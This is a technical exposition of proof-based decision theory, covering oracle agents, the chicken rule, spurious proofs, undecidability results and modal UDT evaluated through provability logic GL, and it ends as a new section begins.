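Another suggestion was to drop step 1 and have the agent ignore every action that S proves it will not take. One reply objected that the agent might then not compare its actions at all. If S proves A()=1, the agent rules out action 2 and takes action 1, whatever the utilities are. Nothing in the algorithm ensures that the proof came from a comparison of outcomes.

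### An agent that is a formula

The oracle is an awkward device to build into a program, and one can avoid mentioning it. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, writes the agent as a formula of PA. The formula defines a function of two inputs, the code number of the universe and an index that tells the agent which player it is. Its value is C or D, as follows:

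- D, if PA proves that the value is C;
- otherwise C, if PA proves that the value is D;
- otherwise C, if for some numbers x and y with x greater than y, PA proves that C yields x and D yields y;
- otherwise D.

The first two lines are the chicken rule. The definition refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma permits. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code number has the property. This does for formulas what quining does for programs.

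A formula does not have to run, so nobody has to compute whether PA proves something. The formula's value is a mathematical fact even if nobody can find it out. Nisan first called the function computable but withdrew the claim after an exchange with a commenter. If it were computable, PA would prove its value, and the first two lines would contradict that proof. In the talk slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev treats programs with provability oracles and sentences of PA as equivalent ways to set up the theory.

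Nisan assumes only that PA remains consistent after adding the axiom that PA is consistent, which is the condition found above for two actions. Under this assumption, the agent takes the better of two options with fixed payoffs, and it cooperates with itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

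The two players have different indices, so PA has to prove that they choose alike. It cannot rule out that the chicken rule applies, so it must consider three cases:

- If PA is inconsistent, the first line gives D for both players.
- If PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, the second line gives C for both.
- Otherwise, suppose that the first player's value is C. It must come from the third line, so PA proves a higher payoff for C than for D. C can yield only 1 or −1, and D only 0 or 2, so the proved payoffs must be 1 and 0. These are the payoffs when the players match. PA therefore proves that they match, which gives the second player the same reason to choose C. The argument also works with the players exchanged.

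So PA proves that the players choose alike in every case. It follows that C yields 1 and D yields 0, so by the third line both choose C. Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem, and this simpler one came after Slepnev remarked that the theorem should not be necessary.

Like Slepnev's first agent, the formula and the oracle program are definitions, not practical tools. Soares and Fallenstein defend this kind of project in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They want a precise definition of a process that finds the best available decision, and accept that nobody could run it. They think someone who cannot define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to design shortcuts for finding it in practice.

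### The same agent without the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen showed that an agent still needs the chicken rule even when an oracle tells it exactly what S proves. His agent is the one from the earlier search-order example. For each action, it goes down a list of possible utilities and records the first for which the oracle answers "yes". It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, breaking ties in favor of the highest-numbered action. The universe's payoff depends only on the action taken, and PA proves the true utility of each action.

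For each action, such an agent records either the true utility or the first utility on the list. PA proves the true one. If PA proves a second one, it also proves that the agent does not take the action. It then proves every utility for that action, including the first on the list, so the agent records that one and stops looking.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem says which action the agent takes, given only the true utilities and the first-checked ones. With two actions, it takes the better one unless two conditions both hold:

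- the true utility of the worse action is higher than the first-checked utility of the better action;
- the first-checked utility of the worse action is also higher than the first-checked utility of the better action.

If both hold, it takes the worse action. With more than two actions, the agent can compare them in pairs by this rule. Exactly one action wins all its comparisons, and the agent takes it.

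The table gives the result for three search orders in the universe where A chooses between 5 and 10.

| First utility checked for action 5 | First utility checked for action 10 | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| −1 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

The first row is the earlier case in which the Löb argument makes A take 5. Both conditions hold there, because 5 is greater than 0.

In the second row, this argument fails because A might record −1 for action 5, but it now works in the other direction. If PA proves A()≠5, A records −1 for action 5 and either 0 or 10 for action 10, so it takes 10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A()≠5. The agent makes the right choice, but records −1 for an action that would have yielded 5.

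To be sure of choosing the best action in every such universe, the agent must start each list with a value at least as high as any possible utility. Benson-Tilsen uses a formal symbol ∞, or the upper limit of the possible utilities if there is one. Starting with ∞ has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that A does not take some action, A would record ∞ for it, and would then take an action with ∞ recorded that PA proves it does not take. PA is sound, so it has no such proof, and the agent records only true utilities.

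Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that no other search order gives this guarantee. Suppose utilities have no upper limit and action a has the lowest first-checked value, 0. There is a universe in which a yields 10 and another action yields 5. If the other action's first-checked value is higher than 0, both conditions hold and the agent never takes a, even if a yields a million.

This corollary covers only agents that work through a list in order. Benson-Tilsen later extended it to any program that bases its choice on the oracle's answers about action-utility statements and halts whatever those answers are. If PA proves the true utility of each action, then for each action the oracle confirms either only that utility or every utility. It confirms every utility exactly when PA proves that the agent does not take the action.

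We can then predict the agent's choice. We first suppose that the oracle confirms every utility for every action, and find which action the agent would take. Only for that action, we change the answers so that the oracle confirms just the true utility, and we find the agent's choice again. We repeat this with each new choice until some action comes up a second time, and that is the action the agent actually takes.

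The agent in the first row of the table first chooses 5. After the change it still records 5 and 0, so it chooses 5 again and the procedure ends. The agent would do this whatever the true utility of action 10 was, because the procedure never used it. An agent that has the chicken rule and checks 5 first also begins by choosing 5. But the oracle still confirms every utility for action 10, so the rule makes the agent choose 10 next. Both true utilities are now in place, and the agent chooses 10 because its utility is higher.

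An agent that always finds the best action must therefore include every action in the procedure in this way. It has to take any action that PA proves it will not take, and otherwise the action with the highest proved utility. It can check the actions in any order, and the order may depend on the utilities of actions it has already checked. The result is stronger than the corollary because it singles out the chicken rule among all halting agents of this kind. It does not apply to most games between several oracle agents, where PA often cannot prove what any action leads to. It also leaves open whether an agent could do equally well if it failed to halt on some pattern of answers that never occurs.

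### Does the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge?

Benson-Tilsen was not satisfied with the rule his theorem supports. The agent seems to damage its self-knowledge on purpose, since it acts to make any proof about its choice impossible. He also thought it unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. Soares and Fallenstein have a similar reservation about evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes it. These probabilities are undefined for an action the agent is certain it won't take. One remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its own choice, but they find this unsatisfactory.

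The loss of self-knowledge is narrow. S can still describe A's code completely and derive what follows from each action. It lacks only the proof that A will not take a particular action, and a stronger system can supply that proof. Benson-Tilsen took his results as a small piece of evidence that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs may have to limit its self-knowledge in this way. He saw this as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about what their beliefs imply.

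*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack and argues that proofs about something correlated with the action can get around it. Suppose the agent always pictures a number just before choosing it. One might prove that it will picture only 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. If it chose 10, it would picture 10, which contradicts what was proved. One can then derive any utility for choosing 10 from this contradiction, without having proved anything directly about the choice.

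This objection does not defeat the agent with an oracle. If S proves that A pictures only 5, and that choosing 10 would mean picturing 10, then S also proves A()≠10 in one more step. The oracle reports everything S proves, however indirectly, so the chicken rule applies. A sound S therefore cannot prove that A pictures only 5. The objection is more serious for an agent that checks only some proofs, because it may use the contradiction before it reaches the extra step. The post's other complaint also remains, because the chicken rule prevents one kind of contradiction but does not explain what makes a statement about an untaken action correct.

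## Why no ordinary program can follow the same rule

Before comparing utilities, Slepnev's agent must establish that S has no proof of A()≠a for any action a. An ordinary program could try to replace the oracle with a search through the proofs of S, but the search never ends. A program that acted without searching would break the chicken rule. An ordinary program also cannot make all the same choices by another method, because some of them depend on whether a given program halts.

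### A search that never ends

A program can list the sentences that S proves, so they form what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a semi-decidable set. The set is not decidable, because no program can also confirm, for every other sentence, that S does not prove it.

To see why, suppose that an ordinary program D always halts and determines correctly whether S proves a given sentence. We can then write a program R that applies D to the sentence "R()=1" and does the opposite:

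```
def R():
    return 2 if D("R()=1") else 1
```

- If D answers "yes", R returns 2. S can trace this run, so it proves R()=2. D is correct, so S also proves R()=1, and S is inconsistent.
- If D answers "no", R returns 1. S can trace this run too, so it proves R()=1, and D was wrong.

So if S is consistent, D cannot exist. Simpson (2008), in *Notes on Undecidability and Incompleteness*, proves the same for every consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction. The contradiction disappears when an oracle replaces D, as it did for the similar agent that a reader of Slepnev's post proposed.

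Looking for some other sign that a sentence is unprovable would not help. If a program could list all the sentences that S does not prove, we could run it alongside a program that lists the theorems of S. We could then decide whether S proves any given sentence by waiting for it to appear in one of the two lists, but no program can decide this for every sentence.

These results are about sentences in general, but A only has to check a few sentences, all about itself. Suppose step 1 of the 2011 algorithm used an unlimited search for a proof of A()≠1 or A()≠2 instead of the oracle. If the search found a proof of A()≠1, A would return 1, and S would also prove A()=1 by tracing the run. The same goes for action 2. So if S is consistent, the search runs forever, and A never reaches step 2.

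This version of A returns nothing, so A()≠1 and A()≠2 are both true. S proves neither, because a proof of either would end the search and make that sentence false.

A could instead alternate between this search and the search for action-utility statements, and act as soon as it has a utility for every action. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent halts. But it acts without establishing that the chicken rule does not apply, and the rule always applies to a program that halts.

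An ordinary program cannot follow the chicken rule by simulating itself. Nesov points out that the simplest way to add the rule would have the agent simulate itself up to its decision, and he presents the oracle as a way around this. A program that starts by simulating itself has to simulate that simulation too, and so on, so it never reaches a decision. For the same reason, an agent cannot run the universe that contains it. *From halting oracles to modal logic* notes that the universe can run the agent, but the agent has to use abstract reasoning, such as proofs.

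### A halting program cannot obey the rule

Suppose an ordinary program A somehow gets past step 1 and returns an action. Assume that it has at least two actions and obeys the chicken rule, so that if S proves of any action that A does not take it, A returns such an action. A contradiction follows:

1. A halts and returns some action a.
2. S proves A()=a by tracing the run.
3. For any other action b, S proves A()≠b, because A returns only one value.
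4. The chicken rule therefore applies, so A returns an action that S proves it does not take.
5. The action A returns is a, so S proves A()≠a.
6. Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other, so S is inconsistent, and therefore unsound.

So if S is consistent, no ordinary program with two or more actions can both halt and obey the rule. The argument doesn't depend on running time, so a faster computer would make no difference.

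A weaker S would not help either. Robinson arithmetic is too weak to prove that 0+x=x for every number x, but Simpson shows that it proves every true sentence of a simple existential form, including those of the form "this program halts with this output". Line 2 therefore holds for any S that contains Robinson arithmetic.

A halting program can follow the rule for the action a that it takes, since a consistent S does not prove A()≠a. But it breaks the rule for the actions it rejects, which are the ones where the rule is needed to prevent spurious proofs.

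Slepnev's agent escapes the contradiction at line 2 because its run in Newcomb's problem includes two "no" answers from the oracle, which S cannot verify. The oracle therefore both gives A information and prevents S from proving what A will choose.

The program that always returns 1 makes the same choice in Newcomb's problem, and S easily proves this. So whether S can prove what a program will choose depends on how the program arrives at its choice.

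### Choices that depend on the halting problem

No ordinary program can work out the oracle agent's choice from the code of an arbitrary universe, even by following a different rule. If one could, it would solve the halting problem. For any single universe, some ordinary program does match the agent's choice, because that choice is one fixed action and a program can return it without working it out.

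Slepnev's agent gives up if some action has no provable utility. To get a choice in every case, let A ignore such actions and take the best of the others, or action 2 if none are left. The agent in *From halting oracles to modal logic* also ignores these actions and has a default, but it lacks the chicken rule, which A keeps. Now take any ordinary program P and put it at the start of the universe:

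```
def U():
    run(P)
    return 10 if A() == 1 else 5
```

If S is sound, A takes action 1 exactly when P halts.

**If P halts, A takes action 1.** S can trace P's run, so it proves that U reaches its last line. It therefore proves "A()=1 implies U()=10" and "A()=2 implies U()=5". Because S is sound, the chicken rule is not triggered and S proves no other utility for either action, as in Lemma 2. A compares 10 with 5 and takes action 1.

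**If P runs forever, A takes action 2.** In this case U never returns a utility, so "U()=u" is false for every u. Suppose S proved a utility for at least one action. Since the chicken rule is not triggered, A would take some action b for which S had proved "A()=b implies U()=u". That implication would have a true premise and a false conclusion, which is impossible if S is sound. So S proves no utility for either action, and A takes its default, action 2.

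We can mechanically write the corresponding U for any program P. A program that predicted A's choice in every universe would therefore solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can do. Slepnev's original agent is just as hard to predict, since it takes action 1 if P halts and gives up if P does not.

P can be a simple program that tries all pairs of integers in turn and halts when it finds a solution to a given equation. For x²+y²=2, P halts and A takes action 1. The equation x²+y²=3 has no integer solution, so P runs forever and A takes action 2. These two cases are easy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem, completed by Yuri Matiyasevich in 1970, that no program can determine for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients whether it has an integer solution. So if we allow equations with any number of unknowns, no ordinary program can predict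 A's choice in every universe that begins with this kind of search.

U may also call the oracle, so we can write a version of U that always finishes. This version avoids the objection that a universe that never returns a utility is not a real decision problem. U uses the oracle to check whether P halts. If P halts, U returns 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Otherwise it returns 0 for both. Suppose A searches only for proofs that an action yields 10, 5 or 0, counts an action's utility as 0 if it finds no such proof, and takes action 2 in a tie. Suppose also that S includes the definition of the oracle.

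If P halts, S proves both payoffs and A takes action 1 as before. If P runs forever, A could take action 1 only if S proved a utility of 5 or 10 for it. S would then have proved a falsehood, since A would take action 1 and receive 0. A therefore takes action 2, so its choice again depends on whether P halts.

### Guessing the choice from outside

An ordinary program can still guess the oracle agent's choice and correct the guess a limited number of times. *What Can Postselection on Halting Decide?* (Farhat and Didehvar, 2026) gives a short proof of the classical result behind this. A yes-or-no problem can be answered with at most k halting questions, all fixed in advance, exactly when an ordinary program can guess the answer and revise the guess at most k times before settling on the correct one.

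When the oracle agent A has two actions, four questions are enough to determine which one it takes. For each action a, they are whether S proves A()≠a and whether S proves any utility for a. Let G be an ordinary program that runs the four searches side by side. At each stage, G counts a search as "yes" if it has succeeded and "no" otherwise, then guesses the action A would take given those answers. An answer can change only from "no" to "yes", so G revises its guess at most four times, and its final guess is correct.

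If S is sound, two of the searches never succeed, because they look for proofs that would trigger the chicken rule. G then revises its guess at most once for each action. Take a universe that pays 5 for action 1 and, after a long computation, 10 for action 2. G may find the easier proof first:

| Proofs found so far | G's guess |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A()=1 implies U()=5 | 1 |
| A()=1 implies U()=5, and A()=2 implies U()=10 | 2 |

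G's first guess, action 2, is correct only because action 2 is the default. G switches to action 1 when it has a utility for that action alone, then returns to action 2 once it can compare the two.

The converse also holds. If a program guesses between two options and changes its guess at most k times, we can ask, for each j from 1 to k, whether there will be a jth change. The number of "yes" answers is the number of changes. The first guess is correct if this number is even, and the other option is correct if it is odd. Farhat and Didehvar also prove that, for each k, there is a problem that can be solved with k+1 changes but not with k.

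Some agents choose each question based on the previous answers, like Benson-Tilsen's agent, which goes down a list of utilities until it gets a "yes". If such an agent asks at most k questions, it could ask at most 2^k−1 different questions across all possible answers. We can ask all of them in advance, so a program can guess the agent's choice with at most 2^k−1 revisions. If the number of questions has no fixed limit, Shoenfield's limit lemma still guarantees a program whose guesses eventually settle on the right choice, as long as the agent always halts. But there may be no way to compute how many revisions the program will need.

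G cannot always determine whether its current guess is final. In the universe that starts by running P, G begins with action 2 and changes to action 1 if P halts. While P is running, the guess may be final, or P may still halt. If G could always identify its final guess, it could return that guess and stop. G would then be an ordinary program that predicts A's choice in every universe, which the reduction rules out.

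If S is sound, G can stop as soon as it has found a utility for every action. Each action has only one provable utility and the chicken rule never triggers, so no later proof can change the guess. This covers every universe for which Slepnev's guarantee holds. An outside program that assumes S is sound needs the oracle only when some action has no provable utility.

G can do this because it is not the agent it reasons about. Proving what G returns doesn't let S prove anything new about A. But a bounded agent, which searches only for proofs up to some length, relies on proofs about its own choice. Once it halts, S proves which actions it did not take, and the agent must avoid relying on such a proof before it acts.

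One could try to turn G into an agent by having it act on its own prediction. The universe would then contain G instead of A, so G would first have to replace every copy of itself in U with the oracle agent. This is easy in Newcomb's problem when the copies are plainly marked. G proves the two usual statements about A, returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

A comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* considers a similar replacement, in which an equivalent agent that S cannot understand replaces the original. It adds that anyone who can find all the copies to replace has already worked out how the universe depends on the agent.

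### When someone else supplies the proofs

Another commenter on the same post argued that the oracle is "only needed for the general case implementation". If someone has already proved that S does not prove A()≠a for any action a, and has also proved the action-utility statements, the agent can use these results without an oracle.

An ordinary program can give the right answer to a particular problem. In Newcomb's problem, someone who accepts the two lemmas has the facts needed to write an ordinary program that takes only the opaque box. This does not conflict with the reduction, which concerns an unlimited range of universes.

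But an ordinary program cannot follow the chicken rule by using the stored facts. Let A be the agent with the oracle, and let A′ be the same program with the oracle's answers replaced by stored copies. The lemmas showed that S does not prove A()≠2, so the stored answer is "no". Once A′ takes A's place in the universe, the rule depends on whether S proves A′()≠2. S does prove it, because A′ is an ordinary program that returns 1 and S can trace its run. The stored "no" is therefore wrong about A′, so A′ breaks the rule, although it still gets 1,000,000.

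A program could also try to find the outside proof itself. Let A be an ordinary program that searches the proofs of a stronger system T, such as ZFC, for a proof that S does not prove A()≠a for any action a. If it finds one, it goes on to step 2. In Newcomb's problem, this also fails:

- Suppose A finds such a proof. S proves a utility for each action, so step 2 finishes and A returns an action.
- S traces the run and proves that A does not take the other action.
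- T can check that proof, so T proves that it exists. But T has also proved that no such proof exists, so T is inconsistent.

If T is consistent, A never finds the proof it is looking for and never acts. A search in S has the same problem, and strengthening T does not remove it. If ZFC is sound, it can prove that S will never predict the oracle agent's choice. It cannot prove this about an ordinary program that halts on finding such a proof, because the program would find the proof, halt, and make the claim false.

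The commenter also suggested replacing the oracle with a routine that sometimes gives up, which might still be enough for Newcomb's problem. This is more promising because it changes the rule as well as the method. Nesov observed that an agent without an oracle only has to avoid predicting its decision before making it. A proof of that decision may exist in S, as long as the agent does not find it before deciding.

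## Provability questions that a finite program can answer

The universes in the hardness proof run an arbitrary program before returning a utility, so no ordinary program can compute the oracle agent's choice in all of them. Many decision problems don't involve running an arbitrary program. In Newcomb's problem and in the choice between 5 and 10, the utility depends only on what A does. In others, it also depends on what S proves about A, as when a predictor searches for a proof that A will take one box. Provability logic can express both kinds of problem, so an ordinary program can work out what the oracle agent does in them.

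### The logic of the box

Provability logic is a small language for statements about what a formal system proves. Its formulas are built from the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies", the box, and letters such as p that stand for unspecified sentences. It cannot mention particular numbers or programs. Logicians have studied it since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The standard version is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. From here on S is PA, so □P means "PA proves P".

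*A primer on provability logic* (2014) relies on two theorems that connect GL to PA, so one can use GL without learning its axioms. Together, the theorems state that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. So GL proves □(□p → p) → □p, because PA can prove Löb's theorem about itself. GL does not prove □p → p, because replacing p with ⊥ would then give PA a proof of its own consistency.

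### Reading a program as formulas

In 2014 Slepnev restated proof-based UDT in this language in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, and Fallenstein wrote *From halting oracles to modal logic* as a tutorial on the translation. The tutorial begins with a universe in which action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 5. Its agent aims only for 10:

```
def A():
    if provable("A()=1 implies U()=10"):
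        return 1
    if provable("A()=2 implies U()=10"):
        return 2
    return 2
```

Here `provable` is a call to the oracle. Write a for "A()=1", u for "U()=10", and ↔ for "if and only if". From the code of the two programs, PA proves:

- a ↔ □(a → u)
- u ↔ a

The last two branches of A both return 2, so only the first question affects the action. Replacing u with a in the first line gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a whatever a is, so it also proves □(a → a), and therefore a. This shows, without an oracle, that the agent takes action 1.

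On the right-hand side of the first line, a occurs only inside a box, while in the second line it occurs outside any box, because U can run A but A has to rely on proofs. Fallenstein used this difference to define two terms in a comment on Slepnev's post. A decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each action, in which every letter is inside a box. A decision problem is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, in which letters may also occur outside boxes.

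An agent with m actions and n outcomes may ask mn questions of the form "does this action imply this outcome?". The tutorial gives a mechanical way to write the agent's formulas, which is to run its code with each of the 2^(mn) possible patterns of answers (16 for two actions and two outcomes) and note the action it returns. The formula for an action lists the patterns that lead to it.

### Solving the equations

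Replacing the outcomes with their formulas puts the agent's action on both sides of an equation. The equation may have no solution, like p ↔ ¬p, or too many, like p ↔ p, which every sentence solves. The fixed point theorem rules out both cases when every p on the right is inside a box. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved the theorem independently. George Boolos, in *The fixed point theorem*, calls it the most striking application of modal logic to provability.

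For any formula φ(p) of this kind, the theorem provides a formula K without the letter p such that GL proves K ↔ φ(K). A program can compute K from φ, and GL proves any two solutions equivalent. Two equations show what the solutions look like:

- p ↔ ¬□p has the solution ¬□⊥. A sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to the consistency of PA.
- p ↔ □p has the solution ⊤, by Löb's theorem. This is the earlier program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1.

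Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used GL to study programs that read each other's source code. They show that the solution is also unique among the sentences of arithmetic, meaning that if PA proves that two sentences solve the equation, PA proves them equivalent. The sentence "A()=1" solves the equation, as PA can prove from A's code, and K solves it too, so PA proves that A()=1 if and only if K. If the equation contains no other letters, K consists only of ⊤, ⊥, connectives and boxes. For agents with more actions, the primer has a version of the theorem that solves several equations together by eliminating one letter at a time.

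Slepnev used tiny equations to show how a sentence can behave like an agent. Let a be true exactly when PA proves that a implies some outcome o:

| Outcome o | Solution for a | Is o true? |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | ⊤ | yes |
| ⊥ | □⊥, which is false | no |
| a | ⊤ | yes |
| ¬a | □⊥, which is false | yes |

The sentence o is false only in the second row, where nothing could have made it true. In the last row, o is true because a is false. No sentence of arithmetic causes another to be true, but whenever some value of a makes o true, a has that value.

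### Modal UDT

The agents so far aim for one fixed outcome. Slepnev's general version, now known as modal UDT, has a finite list of outcomes in order of preference. It collects every provable statement that some action implies some outcome, and takes the action that goes with the best outcome. If there are no such statements, it takes a default action. The same agent can search from the best outcome to the worst:

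```
def A():
    for outcome in outcomes_best_first:
        for action in actions:
            if provable("A()=action implies U()=outcome"):
                return action
    return default
```

In the language of GL, A takes an action if PA proves that it implies some outcome, and proves none of the statements that come earlier in the search. For the default action, the formula adds the case in which PA proves none of the statements at all. If a is the only yes-or-no choice, and the agent prefers u to ¬u, Slepnev's formula is:

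- a ↔ □(a → u) or (□(a → ¬u) and not □(¬a → u))

The agent makes a true if PA proves that a leads to u. It also makes a true if PA proves that a leads to ¬u and does not prove that ¬a leads to u.

This agent has no chicken rule, and Slepnev commented under the post that he no longer remembered why the rule had been necessary. Fallenstein answered that the 2011 agent needed it because that agent looks for only one utility for each action. Modal UDT checks the best outcome first, so it doesn't need the rule, for much the same reason that Benson-Tilsen's search orders don't when they start with the highest possible utility. A would take any action that PA proves it does not take, unless it had already found another action that provably leads to the best outcome. Abram Demski described this in the same discussion as implicitly containing a sort of chicken rule.

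Slepnev left the proof that spurious statements do no harm as an exercise. Suppose PA proves that action b leads to outcome v. A's search stops at this statement or earlier, so it stops at a statement whose outcome is at least as good as v. A then takes the action in that statement, and because PA is sound, A gets that outcome. Hence A always does at least as well as the best outcome that PA proves for any action.

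Spurious statements may still be provable. In Fallenstein's example, an agent A chooses between 5 and 10 and considers 10 first. It checks whether PA proves that A()=10 implies U()=10. PA does, so A takes 10, and PA can prove that too. PA therefore also proves "A()=5 implies U()=10". This does not matter, because A already gets 10 and the spurious statement doesn't imply a higher utility. In general, modal UDT either gets the best outcome on its list or has no spurious statements to find. The argument requires the list to have a best outcome, because the search starts there, so it doesn't apply if utilities have no upper limit.

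### Evaluating the agent in numbered worlds

One could compute the solution K by the method in the proof of the fixed point theorem and then find out whether K is true. It is easier to skip K. Imagine a series of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give each formula a truth value at each world. The connectives work as usual, and the box has one rule:

- □P is true at a world if P is true at all lower-numbered worlds.

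World 0 has no worlds below it, so every formula of the form □P is true there, even □⊥. At world 1, □P is true if P is true at world 0. The agent's formulas mention its action only inside boxes, so its action at any world depends only on the worlds below. We can therefore go through the worlds in order, calculating the agent's action at each one and then the outcome, which may depend directly on that action. After finitely many worlds the action stops changing, and this final action is the one the oracle agent takes.

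Logicians call this kind of evaluation Kripke semantics, and Barasz and colleagues used it to work out how their programs act towards each other. For example, □⊥ is true at world 0 and false at every later world, because ⊥ is false at world 0. It settles on "false", which is right, since PA is consistent. Its negation ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, settles on "true", but it is false at world 0, so □¬□⊥ is false from world 1 on. This agrees with Gödel's second theorem, by which PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

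The final value is the true one because PA proves a formula without letters exactly when the formula is true at every world. If P is true at every world, so is □P. If P is false at some world, □P is false at all higher ones. The final value of □P is therefore true exactly when PA proves P, and combining formulas with connectives keeps their final values correct.

We can also tell in advance when to stop. If B is the number of different boxed sentences in the formulas for A and U, including boxes inside other boxes, then nothing changes after world B.

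*Proof.* A box that becomes false stays false, because the world that made it false lies below every later world. The boxes' truth values at a world determine the value of every other formula there. Now suppose no box changes between world n and world n+1. Every formula then has the same value at both. If a box is true at world n+1, its contents were true at world n, so they are also true at world n+1, and the box is still true at world n+2. So no box changes at that step, and by the same argument none changes later. At least one box therefore becomes false at every step until the values stop changing. With B boxes, this takes at most B steps.

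A finite program can therefore calculate worlds 0 to B and read off the agent's action at world B.

### The 5-and-10 problem, world by world

Take an agent with an explicit chicken rule that checks action 10 first. Write a for "A()=10", so ¬a means that A takes 5. The agent works as follows:

1. If □¬a, take 10.
2. Otherwise, if □a, take 5.
3. Otherwise, compare the utilities that PA proves for the two actions.

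In this universe U()=10 is equivalent to a, and U()=5 to ¬a. The two natural action-utility statements become a → a and ¬a → ¬a, which are true at every world. The spurious statement "A()=10 implies U()=5" becomes equivalent to ¬a, and "A()=5 implies U()=10" becomes equivalent to a. Only two boxes can ever change:

| World | □¬a | □a | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | 10, by the first check |
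| 1 | false | true | 5, by the second check |
| 2 and above | false | false | 10, by comparing utilities |

At world 0 every box is true, and the first check makes A take 10. Since a is true at world 0, □¬a is false from world 1 on. At world 1, □a is still true because a was true at the only earlier world, so the second check makes A take 5. That makes □a false at world 2, where neither check applies and A compares 10 with 5 and takes 10. Boxes that never become false don't count towards the bound, so B is 2 and the table is complete. If A checked action 5 first, it would take 5 at world 0 and 10 at every later world.

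The same method gives a quick version of the Löb argument for an agent that has no chicken rule and asks first about utility 5 for action 5 and utility 0 for action 10. At world 0 the answer to both questions is "yes", so A compares utilities 5 and 0 and takes action 5. Because A does not take action 10 there, "A()=10 implies U()=0" is true at world 0. The answers at world 1 are therefore the same, and A takes action 5 again. It does so at every world, so PA proves A()=5.

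### What worlds 0 and 1 stand for

At world 0, □⊥ is true, so this world describes a theory in which PA is inconsistent. One such theory is PA with the added axiom "PA proves 0=1", the earlier example of a consistent but unsound system. At world 1, □⊥ is false and □□⊥ is true. There PA is consistent but proves that it is not, so adding PA's consistency as an axiom produces a contradiction.

Barasz and colleagues write PA+0 for PA, PA+1 for PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 for PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. World n is the case in which PA+n is the first inconsistent system in the series. All of these systems are consistent because PA is sound, so none of the numbered worlds is the real one. A provability statement's actual truth value is the one it has in every world from some number onward.

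This reading also explains the rule for the box. At world n, PA proves that the world's number is below n. If P is true at all worlds below n, PA can verify this, so at world n it proves P. If P is false at some lower world k, a proof of P would let PA exclude world k. By Löb's theorem, PA can exclude world k only if it excludes every higher world too, and at world n it does not. So at world n, PA does not prove P.

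In the table for the 5-and-10 problem, A would take 5 only if PA+1 were the first inconsistent system. PA cannot rule this out, so it does not prove A()=10. PA+2 rules out worlds 0 and 1, so it proves A()=10. The consistency of PA+1 is the condition found earlier for two actions, that S must remain consistent when its own consistency is added as an axiom.

World 1 also lets the agent assign a single utility to the action it rejects. PA proves "A()=5 implies U()=5" and no other utility for action 5, because A takes 5 only in world 1, and U returns 5 there. A takes 5 in that world because of the chicken rule. Without the rule, A would take 10 in every world, and PA would prove every utility for action 5. But the agent is judging action 5 by a world in which PA proves a false prediction about A. A universe that returns a different utility in such a world can mislead the agent, as it can mislead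 modal UDT.

### Cost and software

For formulas with letters, deciding what GL proves is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, notes that the problem is PSPACE-complete even with a single letter, while formulas without letters take only polynomial time. Letters make the problem harder because a letter can be true at one world and false at another of the same height. A decision procedure therefore has to consider branching arrangements of worlds, instead of just the single numbered series that is enough for formulas without letters.

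Removing the letters does not lower the complexity of every modal logic. Bou and Joosten (2020), in *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard*, contrast GL with K, the most basic standard modal logic, which remains PSPACE-complete without letters. *Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics (extended version)* (2025) gives the polynomial result for every logic between GL and a stronger logic called GL.3.

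With 10 actions, 100 outcomes and no boxes in the universe, a modal UDT agent has 1,000 possible questions, so its choice settles by world 1,000 at the latest. To find that choice, it is enough to run the agent's code once at each world with the answers that hold there, rather than list all 2^1000 patterns of answers.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that evaluates such agents, and they and their coauthors used it to check the results in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The primer found it fast enough for those examples but left open whether the program's techniques would carry over to UDT. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended the program to modal UDT.

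They tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box exactly when PA proves that the agent will take only that box. According to the program, modal UDT takes its default action, whichever that is. This contradicted a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked the proof, they found a mistake. The same answer can be worked out by hand using the numbered worlds. If the agent first considers taking only the opaque box, it does so at world 0, takes both boxes at worlds 1 and 2, and takes only the opaque box at world 3. From world 4 on, the answer to every provability question it checks is "no", so it takes the default action.

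More general tools have to handle formulas that contain propositional letters. *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic* (2023) formalizes GL in HOL Light, a program for writing and checking proofs. It notes that a decision procedure based directly on constructing countermodels (arrangements of worlds in which the formula fails) would need exponential memory, far more than the problem requires.

### Universes that the method does not cover

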